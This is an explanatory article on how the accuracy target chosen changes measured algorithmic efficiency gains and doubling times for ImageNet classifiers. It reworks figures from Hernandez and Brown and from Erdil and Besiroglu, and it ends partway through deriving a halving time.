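# How the choice of accuracy target changes measured efficiency gains in image classification

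## How an efficiency gain is measured at a fixed accuracy

Image classification is the task of naming what a photograph shows. The leading programs for it are neural networks. Training tunes a network's millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, on labelled examples. This takes a lot of computation, but newer networks usually need less than older ones to reach the same accuracy. Researchers use this saving to gauge how fast the algorithms improve. They pick an accuracy, work out how much computation an old network and a new one each need to reach it, and divide the old network's figure by the new one's.

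The best-known measurement of this kind is in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) call one algorithm twice as good as another if it reaches the same accuracy threshold with half the compute. Under this rule, the measured gain can change with the threshold chosen.

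### ImageNet and its two accuracy measures

The photographs behind these figures come from one collection, ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives its size as 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. Most comparisons use a smaller subset, which the organisers of an annual competition chose in 2012. It has 1,000 categories, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation (checking a network on pictures outside its training set) and 100,000 for the final test. Each image has one label. The categories include 120 breeds of dog, which makes the task harder. Human annotators vetted the labels, and Russakovsky and colleagues found five errors when they checked 1,500 of the test images by hand. Because the subset has stayed the same, researchers can score a network from 2012 and one from 2019 on the same pictures.

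For each image, a network gives a score to each of the 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the highest-scoring category is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct category is among the five highest-scoring. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) instead defines these measures as error rates, which are 100% minus the accuracy. Top-5 accuracy makes sense for images that show more than one thing. If a photograph of a whippet on a sofa has the label "whippet", a network that ranks "sofa" first and "whippet" second is wrong on top-1 but correct on top-5.

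An accuracy percentage is ambiguous unless the measure is named. Hernandez and Brown state their targets in top-5 accuracy, with 79.1% as AlexNet-level and 92.9% as the level of ResNet-50, a widely used network from 2015. Erdil and Besiroglu use top-1 accuracy and put AlexNet at around 63%. AlexNet's score also varies within top-5 accuracy, since its original paper reported 83.0% and the open-source version that Hernandez and Brown trained reaches about 79.1%. Part of that gap may come from scoring, because Hernandez and Brown show the network one central crop of each image and not every original paper did so.

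### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning additions and multiplications of decimal numbers, in a training run. For each training image, a forward pass turns the pixels into category scores, and a backward pass calculates how to adjust each weight to bring the scores closer to the correct label. An epoch uses every image in the training set once. Hernandez and Brown trained most of their networks for 90 epochs.

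The total follows by multiplication:

$$C = 3 \times f \times N \times E$$

Here *f* is the number of operations in one forward pass, *N* the number of images per epoch and *E* the number of epochs. The 3 stands for one forward pass plus a backward pass that takes about twice as many operations. *Backward forward FLOP ratio*, an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, explains the doubling. In every layer after the first, the backward pass computes how the error depends on the layer's weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that the preceding layer can be adjusted too. Each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass through the layer. The first layer needs only the weight calculation because no layer precedes it. The ratio of backward to forward operations can range from 1:1 to 3:1 depending on the network, but it is close to 2:1 for deep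 convolutional networks such as AlexNet and ResNet-50. Epoch AI's companion guide, *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, calls the whole formula a heuristic that can be inaccurate for particular designs.

For AlexNet, with 0.77 billion operations per image, 1.28 million images per epoch and 90 epochs, the formula gives about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. This matches OpenAI's published figure of 3.1 teraflop/s-days, where one teraflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a trillion operations per second. Hernandez and Brown's appendix contains two errors that affect anyone repeating the calculation. The printed formula omits the factor of 3, although the totals include it, and the column that lists 266.1 for AlexNet is headed "teraflop/s-days" when the unit is petaFLOP (10¹⁵ operations).

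Studies also count operations differently. Computers often fuse a multiplication and an addition into a single instruction, which Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of models, counts as two FLOP and some software counts as one. Erdil and Besiroglu put AlexNet at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 1.8 times Hernandez and Brown's figure, and this difference in counting probably explains much of the gap. Within one study, the choice of convention doesn't affect the measured gain, because it multiplies the FLOP counts of the old and new networks by the same constant, which cancels in their ratio. The factor of 3 cancels in the same way. The ratio can be wrong if the old network's count comes from one paper and the new network's from another.

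Hernandez and Brown's FLOP count covers only the final training run, not the tuning runs before it or any automated search for a good network design, but it does not depend on the chip. Other benchmarks also fix an accuracy but measure something else. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018) describes a contest that ran from November 2017 to April 2018 and recorded the time and dollar cost of training to 93% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet. Entrants cut the cost from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, but Hernandez and Brown point out that this reduction reflects better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the hardware as well as better algorithms.

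Dahl, Schneider and colleagues removed the hardware effect differently in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023). Their contest, AlgoPerf, sets an error rate for each task in advance and ranks training methods by how fast they reach it on identical machines. The version in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) still works this way. Its ImageNet targets are 22.569% error for ResNet-50 and 22.691% for a Vision Transformer (a newer type of network), or about 77.4% and 77.3% accuracy. AlgoPerf holds the network fixed and varies the training method, while Hernandez and Brown mostly do the reverse, so a gain on one measure need not match a gain on the other.

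### The learning curve

A learning curve plots a network's accuracy against the compute used to train it so far. Researchers measure accuracy on the validation images after each epoch and convert epochs into FLOP with the formula above. Accuracy usually rises steeply at first, then more and more slowly, until it reaches a plateau, the accuracy beyond which further training no longer improves that network.

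The compute needed to reach a target accuracy *a*, written *C(a)*, is found where the curve of accuracy against compute first reaches *a*. Hernandez and Brown count the whole epochs a network takes to match or beat their AlexNet, so for a network that needs only four or five epochs, rounding alone can change *C(a)* by a quarter or a fifth.

Plotting models' accuracy against compute shows more than comparing them at a single accuracy. In Hernandez and Brown's plot, GoogLeNet, a 2014 design, is more accurate than AlexNet at every amount of compute. VGG-11, from the same year, needs more compute than AlexNet at every accuracy both can reach, including 368 petaFLOP against 266 at AlexNet-level accuracy (79.1%). But it ends up well above AlexNet, at about 87% top-5 accuracy in their runs. VGG-11 therefore looks less efficient than AlexNet when the target is 79.1%, while at 85% the two can't be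 compared because AlexNet doesn't reach that accuracy.

The curve also depends on the training recipe, meaning everything in training other than the network's structure. The recipe includes the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Hernandez and Brown began with a standard schedule that cut the learning rate tenfold at fixed points, and many of their networks reached AlexNet-level accuracy at exactly epoch 31, just as the first cut took effect. When they replaced the steps with a smooth decline, measured efficiency often rose by a factor of 2 to 4, with no meaningful change in final accuracy. The choice of schedule can therefore substantially change the compute needed to reach a low accuracy target while barely affecting final accuracy.

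### The efficiency factor and the doubling time

With a cost for each network at each accuracy, the efficiency factor is

$$R(a) = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(a)}{C_{\text{new}}(a)}$$

An efficiency gain of 4 at a given accuracy target means that the newer network reaches the target with a quarter of the compute. Because the training set is the same size for both networks, the gain is the reduction in epochs multiplied by the reduction in operations per image. GoogLeNet reaches AlexNet-level accuracy in 8 epochs, about 11 times fewer than AlexNet's 90, but it needs 2.6 times as many operations per image. The net gain is therefore a factor of 4.3.

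To compare gains over periods of different length, researchers convert the factor into a doubling time. Suppose efficiency doubles every *d* months. After *T* months it has doubled *T/d* times, so *R* equals 2 to the power *T/d*, and solving for *d* gives

$$d = \frac{T}{\log_2 R(a)}$$

An efficiency gain of a factor of 8 over 36 months is three doublings, so the doubling time is 12 months. The compute needed to reach the target halves in the same time, which is why some papers use the term "halving time". The formula uses only the two endpoints and spreads the gain evenly between them, whether progress was steady or came in a single jump.

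### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An old network needs 10, 20 and 90 units of compute to reach 70%, 75% and 79% accuracy, and its accuracy levels off just above 80%. A network from seven years (84 months) later needs 2, 3 and 5 units for the same three targets and can exceed 82%.

| Target | Old network | New network | Efficiency factor | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
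| 70% | 10 | 2 | 5 | about 36 months |
| 75% | 20 | 3 | 6.7 | about 31 months |
| 79% | 90 | 5 | 18 | about 20 months |
| 82% | never reached | reached | none | none |

The two networks and their dates are the same in every row, so the change in accuracy target alone nearly doubles the apparent pace of progress. Because the doubling time depends on the logarithm of the efficiency factor, it shrinks only 1.8-fold between the first row and the third, while the factor grows 3.6-fold.

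Hernandez and Brown wrote for policymakers, economists, industry leaders and would-be researchers, who use such figures to judge how fast AI is advancing and how much money and attention to give it. The accuracy target matters to these readers because extending the 20-month doubling time for another seven years gives a further 18-fold saving, while extending the 36-month one gives a 5-fold saving.

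The ratio between the two networks grows mostly because the old network needs many more units for each extra point of accuracy as it nears its plateau. It needs 2 units per point between 70% and 75%, and 17.5 units per point between 75% and 79%. The new network's requirement rises more slowly, from 0.2 to 0.5 units per point over the same ranges, because its plateau is further off.

A simple rule reproduces the invented figures to within rounding. Let the cost of a target be inversely proportional to its distance from the plateau, both in percentage points: 100 / (80.1 − *a*) for the old network and 30 / (85 − *a*) for the new one. Then

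$$R(a) = \frac{100}{30} \times \frac{85 - a}{80.1 - a}$$

The fraction on the right grows as *a* rises, without limit as *a* nears 80.1. At a target of 80%, the old network would need 1,000 units and the new one 6, which gives a factor of about 167 and a doubling time of about 11 months. The factor is nine times what it was at a target one point lower. If the two networks had the same plateau, the fraction would equal 1 and the factor would be 3.3 at every target. Real learning curves may not follow such a simple rule, but here the target affects the factor only because the plateaus differ.

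AlexNet needed more compute per point of accuracy as its training neared a plateau. Hernandez and Brown report that it reached 78.8% top-5 accuracy after 62 epochs and its final 79.1% after 90, so the last 0.3 points took nearly a third of the compute. They note that if training had stopped at epoch 62, their headline efficiency factor would have been 30 instead of 44. They list this as a limitation but leave it uncorrected, because they saw no way to fix it without making the measurement much harder to explain.

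The method cannot measure an efficiency gain above the old network's plateau. The old network never reaches 82%, however long it trains, so there is no compute figure to divide by the new network's 10 or so units. A larger network of the old design might reach 82%, though some real designs have fallen short even when scaled up, and its compute would be a different quantity from the one in the table. For comparisons that yield only an "astronomical number" with little meaning, Hernandez and Brown recommend studying the whole graph of performance against compute.

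## The case that the target matters little

The main evidence that the 44-fold figure depends little on the accuracy chosen comes from Hernandez and Brown themselves. They measured the gain in detail at AlexNet-level accuracy and more briefly at ResNet-50-level accuracy. They report that efficiency doubled every 16 months at the lower target and every 17 months at the higher one. Both figures end with networks from May 2019, so they describe the first seven years after AlexNet.

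### Sixteen networks at AlexNet-level accuracy

The AlexNet-level comparison covers sixteen networks. Hernandez and Brown retrained most of them from public code rather than use the training compute reported in the original papers. The majority were example models for PyTorch, a neural network library. For MobileNet and ShuffleNet, two families of small networks that need few operations per image, they used versions published by other programmers. The exception was EfficientNet-b0, which Tan and Le introduced in *EfficientNet* (2019). Mingxing Tan sent Hernandez and Brown points from its learning curve.

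In their 90-epoch runs, they updated the weights after every 256 images and mostly kept PyTorch's suggested settings. To check those settings, they trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, with three starting learning rates and three total reductions in the rate, and found that the suggested values did best.

Their one substantial change was the smoothly declining learning rate, which they used for every network except AlexNet. With that schedule, ResNet-50 reached AlexNet-level accuracy in 8 epochs, using 119 petaFLOP. At the 31 epochs typical of the stepped schedule, it would have used about 460 petaFLOP. AlexNet used 266, so ResNet-50, from 2015, would have looked less efficient than AlexNet, from 2012.

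When they appeared, six of the sixteen networks reached the target with less compute than any earlier network in the comparison.

| Network | Date | Epochs to reach target | Billion operations per image | Training compute (petaFLOP) | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 266 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 61 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 24 | 11 |
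| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 13 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 11 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 6.0 | 44 |

The ShuffleNets needed at least five times as many epochs as EfficientNet-b0, but they set records because they used so few operations per image. EfficientNet-b0 uses nearly three times as many operations per image as a ShuffleNet, but it set its record by needing only four epochs.

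The other ten networks never held the record, though some were important designs. ResNet-50 appeared more than a year after GoogLeNet and reached a higher final accuracy, 92.8% against 88.0% in Hernandez and Brown's own runs. But it needed almost twice as much compute to reach 79.1%, so it doesn't count as progress at this target. Wide ResNet-50, a version with more units in each layer, needed more compute than AlexNet, as did VGG-11.

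A 44-fold gain over the 84 months from June 2012 to May 2019 is about 5.5 doublings, or one every 15.4 months. Hernandez and Brown give 16 months. They may have fitted a trend, because a straight line through all six records on a logarithmic scale gives 15.8 months. Their summary table lists the period as six years, which would imply 13 months, but the networks' dates support the seven years in the text. They put the gain from Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip every two years, at 11-fold over the same period.

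### Where the 44-fold gain came from

Hernandez and Brown credit five ideas:

- Sparsity, which connects each unit in a layer to only some of the units before it and so saves operations.
- Batch normalization, which rescales the values passing between layers so that training is more stable.
- Residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it back to the output.
- Architecture search, in which a program tries out many designs.
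- Appropriate scaling, which means choosing a network of the right size for the target.

Hernandez and Brown put rough numbers on some of these. They credit sparsity with at least GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold gain, because GoogLeNet's designers had cited it as their main inspiration. ShuffleNet v2's gain was 25-fold, which leaves a factor of 5.8 for batch normalization and residual connections together. Going from ShuffleNet v2 to EfficientNet-b0 added a further factor of 1.8, which Hernandez and Brown associate with architecture search. They ran some tests that removed one feature at a time, but say they relied mainly on less direct evidence, including the designers' own claims about each network.

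One of these figures comes from a different accuracy target. Batch normalization's inventors had reported a 14-fold cut in the operations needed to reach the accuracy of Inception, a network of GoogLeNet's type. In Hernandez and Brown's analysis, a 5.8-fold cut remains for batch normalization and residual connections combined at AlexNet-level accuracy. The comparison is loose because the baselines also differ, but it suggests that a single technique can be worth much more at one target than at another.

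The choice of network size affects the comparison. Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 in two steps, reducing its depth, width and input resolution, and the smaller version reached AlexNet-level accuracy with 2.1 times less compute. A low target favours small networks, so the best member of a family at 79.1% accuracy may be a poor choice at 92.9%. Hernandez and Brown judged AlexNet to be the right size for its own accuracy, and EfficientNet-b0 and ShuffleNet v2 to be close to the right size for that target.

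Hernandez and Brown thought their 44-fold estimate was more likely to be too low than too high. Designers usually tune a network for its final accuracy, so only AlexNet had been heavily tuned for AlexNet-level accuracy, and tuning the newer networks for that target could only raise the factor. They also believed that their AlexNet started training from better initial weights than the original had, which would have made the old network seem to need less compute than it did. Finally, they argued that the method leaves out the larger gains that make a new level of accuracy possible.

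### The check at ResNet-50-level accuracy

Hernandez and Brown wrote that one might worry that the rate of progress is "very sensitive to performance level chosen", so they carried out what they call a shallow investigation at a second level. They used 92.9% top-5 accuracy, the final accuracy of PyTorch's ResNet-50. Tan again supplied the figure for the newer network, EfficientNet-b1, which is slightly larger than b0 and reached that accuracy after 71 epochs.

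Hernandez and Brown found a tenfold efficiency gain over four years at ResNet-50-level accuracy, a doubling time of 17 months. They were surprised that this was so close to the 16 months they had found at AlexNet-level accuracy. They had feared that the rate would depend heavily on the level of performance, and they added that this "may still be the case". Erdil and Besiroglu later estimated that the rate could vary about tenfold with the target.

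The same paper also finds nearly the same rate of improvement at two accuracy targets for inference, the use of a finished network to classify new images, measured in operations per image. At AlexNet-level accuracy, a ShuffleNet needed 18 times fewer operations than AlexNet after five years, a doubling time of 15 months. At ResNet-50-level accuracy, EfficientNet-b0 needed 10 times fewer than ResNet-50 after three and a half years, a doubling time of 13 months. The number of training epochs does not affect these figures. *EfficientNet* supports the tenfold reduction, giving b0 93.3% top-5 accuracy with 0.39 billion operations per image and ResNet-50 93.0% with 4.1 billion. However, each rate comes from comparing only two networks, and it measures the computation needed to use networks, not to train them.

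Hernandez and Brown suspected that the pattern might extend beyond image classification. They reasoned that most of the ideas behind the gain had little to do with photographs, and that other tasks with heavy investment and widely recognised progress would probably improve at similar rates. They were less sure about tasks without those features, such as some kinds of reasoning, where the same techniques might bring only small gains. When OpenAI announced the results, it repeated that it had few data points and that it was unclear how far the trends would generalise.

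Their own figures for machine translation agree less well across targets. The Transformer, a 2017 design, matched the older Seq2Seq system with 61 times less compute three years later, and matched GNMT, a stronger system, with 9 times less compute one year later. The stated doubling times are 6 months for the Seq2Seq target and 4 months for the GNMT target. That gap is much wider, in relative terms, than the one between 16 and 17 months, although the two comparisons also cover different periods.

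### The cost of AlexNet's last 0.3 points

The measured efficiency gain at AlexNet-level accuracy would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold if AlexNet's training had stopped at epoch 62. The last 28 epochs added 0.3 points of accuracy and used about 83 petaFLOP, enough to train EfficientNet-b0 to AlexNet-level accuracy nearly fourteen times.

The effect on the doubling time is smaller. A 30-fold gain over 84 months means a doubling every 17.1 months, against 15.4 for a 44-fold gain. That 1.7-month difference is still larger than the one-month gap between the two targets that surprised Hernandez and Brown. A few tenths of a point of accuracy at the end of one old network's training change the doubling time more than raising the target from 79.1% to 92.9% appears to.

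This happens because both targets are the final accuracy of a well-known network. AlexNet and ResNet-50 each reach their target only at the end of a full training run, where extra accuracy takes the most compute. The check therefore changes the level of accuracy but leaves the older network at the same position on its learning curve. Hernandez and Brown did not report a test with the target set a point below ResNet-50's final accuracy, which would have changed that position. In their run ResNet-50 reached only 92.8%, so it never met the 92.9% target. The compute they count for it is that of the complete training run, rather than the compute needed to reach the target.

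The ratio is also sensitive to how EfficientNet-b0 was trained. The usual recipe begins with five epochs of warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually from a low value. Tan instead ran a special version with one warm-up epoch, which reached AlexNet-level accuracy in four epochs, and the headline figure depends on that run. If b0 had needed eight epochs, the factor would have been 22 and the doubling time about 19 months. At the higher target, four extra epochs would add less than 6% to EfficientNet-b1's 71.

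Rounding up to whole epochs may instead understate the gain. If b0 needed only slightly more than three epochs, the factor would be close to 59. The AlexNet-level doubling time of 16 months is a reasonable central figure, but small changes in training or counting methods could move it by two or three months.

### Recalculating the ResNet-50-level gain

The stated figures for the second target are inconsistent. A tenfold gain over four years implies a doubling time of about 14 months, but the stated doubling time is 17 months, which would give a gain of about 7-fold. Hernandez and Brown do not print their calculation, but it can be redone from published inputs. Neither they nor OpenAI published the recalculated numbers in the rest of this section.

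Their costs appear in OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public list of record results that accompanied the paper. For ResNet-50-level accuracy, the list has 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1. The ratio is about 23, but the "reduction factor" in the next column is 10.

The formula for training compute helps to find the error. One teraflop/s-day is 86.4 petaFLOP. *EfficientNet* gives b1 about 0.70 billion operations per image, so 71 epochs of 1.28 million images make

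$$71 \times 0.70 \times 10^9 \times 1.28 \times 10^6 \approx 64 \text{ petaFLOP} \approx 0.74 \text{ teraflop/s-days}$$

This is almost exactly the listed 0.75, and it counts only the forward pass. With the factor of 3 for the forward and backward passes, the total is about 2.2 teraflop/s-days. The ResNet-50 entry seems to include the factor. Its listed figure is 17, and at 3.86 billion operations per image and 90 epochs, training takes 15.4 teraflop/s-days with the factor and 5.1 without it.

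The omission looks like a slip rather than a different convention. The worked examples in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an earlier study of how much compute famous training runs had used, explicitly include the factor of 3. The EfficientNet-b0 entry in the list of records, 0.069 teraflop/s-days, also includes it, since the forward pass alone would come to 0.023.

Counting both networks the same way gives

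$$R = \frac{90 \times 3.86}{71 \times 0.70} \approx 7.0$$

If the listed 17 for ResNet-50 is kept and only the 0.75 is tripled, the factor is 7.6. Either value fits the stated doubling time of 17 months over four years much better than 10 does, so Hernandez and Brown may have calculated it from a correct factor and then printed a wrong one.

It is unclear where the 10 came from. It may have been carried over by mistake from the inference comparison, in which EfficientNet-b0 needs about a tenth of ResNet-50's operations per image, or it may reflect a longer training run for ResNet-50. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which introduced ResNet-50, reports training runs of up to 600,000 steps of 256 images, or about 120 epochs. With 120 epochs at the paper's count of 3.8 billion operations per image, EfficientNet-b1's gain would be about 9-fold.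 But the 92.9% target comes from PyTorch's version of ResNet-50, and 120 epochs would not produce the listed 17 teraflop/s-days. As with AlexNet, the factor depends heavily on how long the old network was trained.

OpenAI's list also misdates ResNet-50, giving 10 January 2015, but He and colleagues released their paper in December of that year. The list's four dates for older and newer translation systems all fall in January too, though those papers appeared in other months, so whoever compiled it probably lost the month while entering the dates. EfficientNet came out in May 2019, about 41.6 months after the ResNet-50 paper. Hernandez and Brown's summary table rounds this period to four years, while their inference comparison between the same two families of network uses three and a half.

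The choice of factor and period together determines the doubling time, in months:

| Efficiency factor | Source of the factor | From December 2015 (41.6 months) | Four years, as stated (48 months) | From January 2015, as listed (52.6 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | epochs and operations, counted alike | 15 | 17 | 19 |
| 7.6 | listed costs, with the factor of 3 restored | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| 10 | stated by Hernandez and Brown | 13 | 14 | 16 |
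| 23 | listed costs, taken as they stand | 9 | 11 | 12 |

The full range is 9 to 19 months, but some entries are less credible than others. The factor of 23 appears to come from an arithmetic error, and the January date is wrong. With consistent counting and the actual publication dates, the doubling time is 14 to 15 months. This is slightly shorter than the 17 months Hernandez and Brown reported, but still close to the 15 to 16 months at AlexNet-level accuracy. The errors therefore do not overturn their conclusion that the two rates are similar.

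The correction does make the agreement look less precise. Over a shorter period with fewer doublings, errors in the compute estimates have a larger effect on the doubling time. In its earlier study, OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of 2 to 3. Counting operations for a known network is more accurate than that, but a twofold error would still move the doubling time to 11 or 23 months at ResNet-50-level accuracy, and to 13 or 19 months at AlexNet-level accuracy.

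### The same years at both targets

The two doubling times also cover different periods. The AlexNet-level figure averages over seven years, while the ResNet-50-level figure starts in December 2015. Progress at the AlexNet level was faster in the second half of those seven years. GoogLeNet still held the AlexNet-level record in December 2015, so efficiency improved 4.3-fold in the first three and a half years, doubling every 20 months. In the next three and a half years, the record fell from 61 petaFLOP to 6, a tenfold gain and a doubling every 12 months.

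Over the same years, efficiency doubled every 12 months at AlexNet-level accuracy and about every 15 months at ResNet-50-level accuracy. The rates still differ by much less than a factor of two, but they are not as close as the doubling times of 16 and 17 months. Those two figures were close partly because the one for the higher target covers a fast period, while the one for the lower target also includes a slower period.

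A stricter comparison uses ResNet-50 as the older network at both accuracy targets. ResNet-50 needed 119 petaFLOP to reach AlexNet-level accuracy and EfficientNet-b0 needed 6, a 20-fold gain. At ResNet-50-level accuracy, the gain from ResNet-50 to EfficientNet-b1 was 7-fold. Raising the target cut the gain by nearly two thirds and lengthened the doubling time from about 10 months to 15, even though the network families and dates were the same.

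In the invented example, by contrast, a higher target always made the gain larger. Much of the difference comes from network size. ResNet-50 is larger than needed for AlexNet-level accuracy, and Hernandez and Brown's shrunken version, with its 2.1-fold saving, would lower the 20-fold gain to about 9-fold. Using the best-sized ResNet at each target would give gains of roughly 9-fold and 7-fold, which support the view that the target matters little, while using ResNet-50 throughout would give 20-fold and 7-fold.

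The 7-fold figure may be too low. The recipe in *EfficientNet* lowers the learning rate by 3% every 2.4 epochs, so if Tan's run of b1 followed it, the rate at epoch 71 was still about 40% of its starting value. That schedule was designed for b1's final accuracy of 94.4%, not for reaching 92.9% as quickly as possible. Changing the schedule had often raised measured efficiency 2 to 4 times at AlexNet-level accuracy, but Hernandez and Brown made no similar adjustment for b1 beyond the shorter warm-up.

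They also left out EfficientNet-b0, which ends at 93.3%, above the ResNet-50-level target of 92.9%. It needs 0.39 billion operations per image against b1's 0.70 billion, so it would have taken less total computation than b1 to reach the target if it got there within 127 epochs. They don't report whether it did.

Differences in training recipe also complicate the comparison. EfficientNet was trained with automatically chosen image distortions and other newer methods, and *EfficientNet* attributes the model's gains partly to "better training settings". Hernandez and Brown trained their ResNet-50 with a plain older recipe. It is reasonable to count a better recipe as algorithmic progress, but a ResNet-50 trained with the newer methods might have reached 92.9% before its last epoch, which would shrink the gain.

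None of these adjustments changes the rate of progress tenfold, and most of the plausible doubling times at the two targets fall between 10 and 20 months. But the one-month gap can't be treated as a measurement of how little the target matters, because choices about size, schedule and dates each change the result by more than a month.

The AlexNet-level trend rests on six record-holders among sixteen networks, so an error in one from the middle of the period would barely change it. The ResNet-50-level rate rests on only two networks, so an error in either would change the whole result. At this target, Hernandez and Brown had no intermediate network to show whether the gain came steadily or in one jump, and no older one to extend the period before December 2015.

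OpenAI set up its list in April 2020, intending to add more entries, and invited other researchers to submit results for image classifiers trained only on ImageNet. The list last changed on 1 June 2020, and in January 2025 its ResNet-50-level table still contained only ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-b1.

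## The case that the target can change the rate tenfold

Erdil and Besiroglu used statistics instead of retraining to estimate how the measured rate changes as the target rises, which two networks at a single higher target can't show. They fitted an equation to published results for 124 ImageNet classifiers, linking accuracy to compute, training data and year. In their August 2023 revision, they put the overall halving time at about nine months. They concluded that the halving time could be about ten times shorter for a hard accuracy target than for an easy one.

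### The argument from easy and hard targets

A newer network can beat an older one because it uses better algorithms, because its designers spent more compute on it, or both. Erdil and Besiroglu object that in a fixed-target comparison, the share of the improvement credited to each cause depends on the target. An early network can reach an easy target with a modest amount of extra compute, which makes the newer algorithms look unimportant. But it might need an arbitrarily large amount to reach a target close to the best current accuracy, and nearly all of the improvement then appears to come from algorithms.

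They convert Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time into efficiency growth of about 68% a year. They doubt that this rate describes progress in general, because it was measured on one benchmark at one target, AlexNet-level accuracy, which they consider low.

A comparison at a low accuracy target can also miss designs whose advantage appears only at large scale, because networks reach that target with little compute. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a discussion of chess programs that some algorithmic improvements help at any scale, while others adapt a method to bigger computers. In 2022, for example, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a miniature Vision Transformer only as much compute as a 1989 network for reading handwritten postcodes had used, and it performed poorly. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore judged each design at the scale its inventors had chosen,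 using the results in the original papers.

### The 124 published models

The dataset extends the one behind *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. Erdil and Besiroglu included at most three of the best models from each paper. They left out re-implementations because they found the reported accuracies unreliable and because a new copy of an old network may benefit from software its designers didn't have. They also left out networks found by automated architecture search, which they thought likely to respond differently to added compute.

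The architecture-search rule excludes EfficientNet, the model family behind Hernandez and Brown's results at both targets, but this doesn't explain why the two studies found different rates. Without EfficientNet-b0, the AlexNet-level record would be ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold gain by June 2018, which still gives a doubling time of about 15.5 months.

Few papers state how much compute training took, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it. They either used the usual formula for training compute or multiplied the reported training time by the number of chips, their peak speed and the fraction of that peak achieved in training. When they couldn't work out the fraction, they often assumed 30%. If the chips in one of those runs actually reached 60%, the estimate for that network is half what it should be.

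The dataset gives each model's final accuracy and total training compute but no learning curves, so it doesn't show directly when a network passed a lower target. Hernandez and Brown's networks all learned from the same images, but this dataset includes models such as BiT-L and ViT-H/14, which were first trained on much larger collections. The equation therefore needs a term for data as well as one for compute.

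### The fitted equation

Apart from random noise, accuracy in the equation is the product of two S-shaped terms:

$$P = \sigma(C) \times \sigma(D), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here *P* is top-1 accuracy as a fraction, and σ is the logistic function, which climbs from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. *C* is effective compute and *D* is effective data, both on a logarithmic scale:

$$C = \alpha_1 + \alpha_{\text{year}} (\text{year} - 2012) + \alpha_{\text{compute}} \ln(\text{compute})$$

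$$D = \beta_1 + \beta_{\text{year}} (\text{year} - 2012) + \beta_{\text{data}} \ln(\text{images})$$

"Effective" means that a later year has the same effect as more compute or more images, so the two year coefficients represent algorithmic progress. The coefficient in *C* measures how much better networks use compute each year, and the one in *D* measures how much better they use images.

The equation expresses compute and images as multiples of AlexNet's. For AlexNet, in 2012, the logarithms and year terms are zero, which leaves only α₁ and β₁. With the fitted values below, σ(C) is 0.71 and σ(D) is 0.86, so the predicted accuracy is about 61%, close to AlexNet's actual 63%.

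Accuracy is the product of σ(C) and σ(D), so it can't exceed either. As a network gets more compute, σ(C) approaches 1 and accuracy approaches σ(D). This limit, the data ceiling, rises only with more images or a later year.

Erdil and Besiroglu chose this form partly because it resembles the scaling laws that others had fitted to language models. When accuracy is high, the error is roughly a term that shrinks as a power of compute plus a term that shrinks as a power of the number of images. With their coefficients, ten times more compute cuts the compute term by about 30%, and one year of algorithmic progress cuts it by about 15%.

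The equation also assumes that a year's improvement in compute use has the same effect as multiplying compute by a fixed factor, for small and large networks alike. This matters for the choice of target, and it fits poorly with the argument that some designs help only at large scale. A second assumption is that algorithms improve at a constant yearly rate. Erdil and Besiroglu say they assumed this because they had too few models from the early years to estimate each year separately, and they warn readers not to conclude that progress was steady.

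### The coefficients and the nine-month halving time

| Coefficient | What it measures | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ | starting level of effective compute | 0.889 | 0.584 to 1.920 |
| α_year | yearly improvement in using compute | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
| α_compute | effect of more compute | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| β₁ | starting level of effective data | 1.783 | 1.194 to 2.315 |
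| β_year | yearly improvement in using data | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 |
| β_data | effect of more images | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 |

The intervals come from bootstrapping, which means refitting the equation, here 100 times, each time to a random resample of the models. The paper describes them as 95% intervals in its table but as 90% intervals in its text. With only 100 refits, the ends of a 95% interval would depend on the two or three most extreme refits on each side.

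The yearly gain in compute efficiency is clearly positive, while the gain in data efficiency is much smaller and its interval includes zero. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that better algorithms mostly let researchers get more from their compute.

They had trouble estimating the coefficients. They used priors to keep the fit stable, which are starting assumptions that pull each coefficient towards zero unless the data support another value. Without priors, about 5% of the refits gave unrealistic values for the effect of data. The equation can also fit the models almost equally well with quite different coefficients, and 2% to 5% of refits settled on one of these alternatives, depending on the exact version of the equation.

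The halving time follows from two of the coefficients. It is the time that algorithmic progress takes to add as much to *C* as a doubling of compute would:

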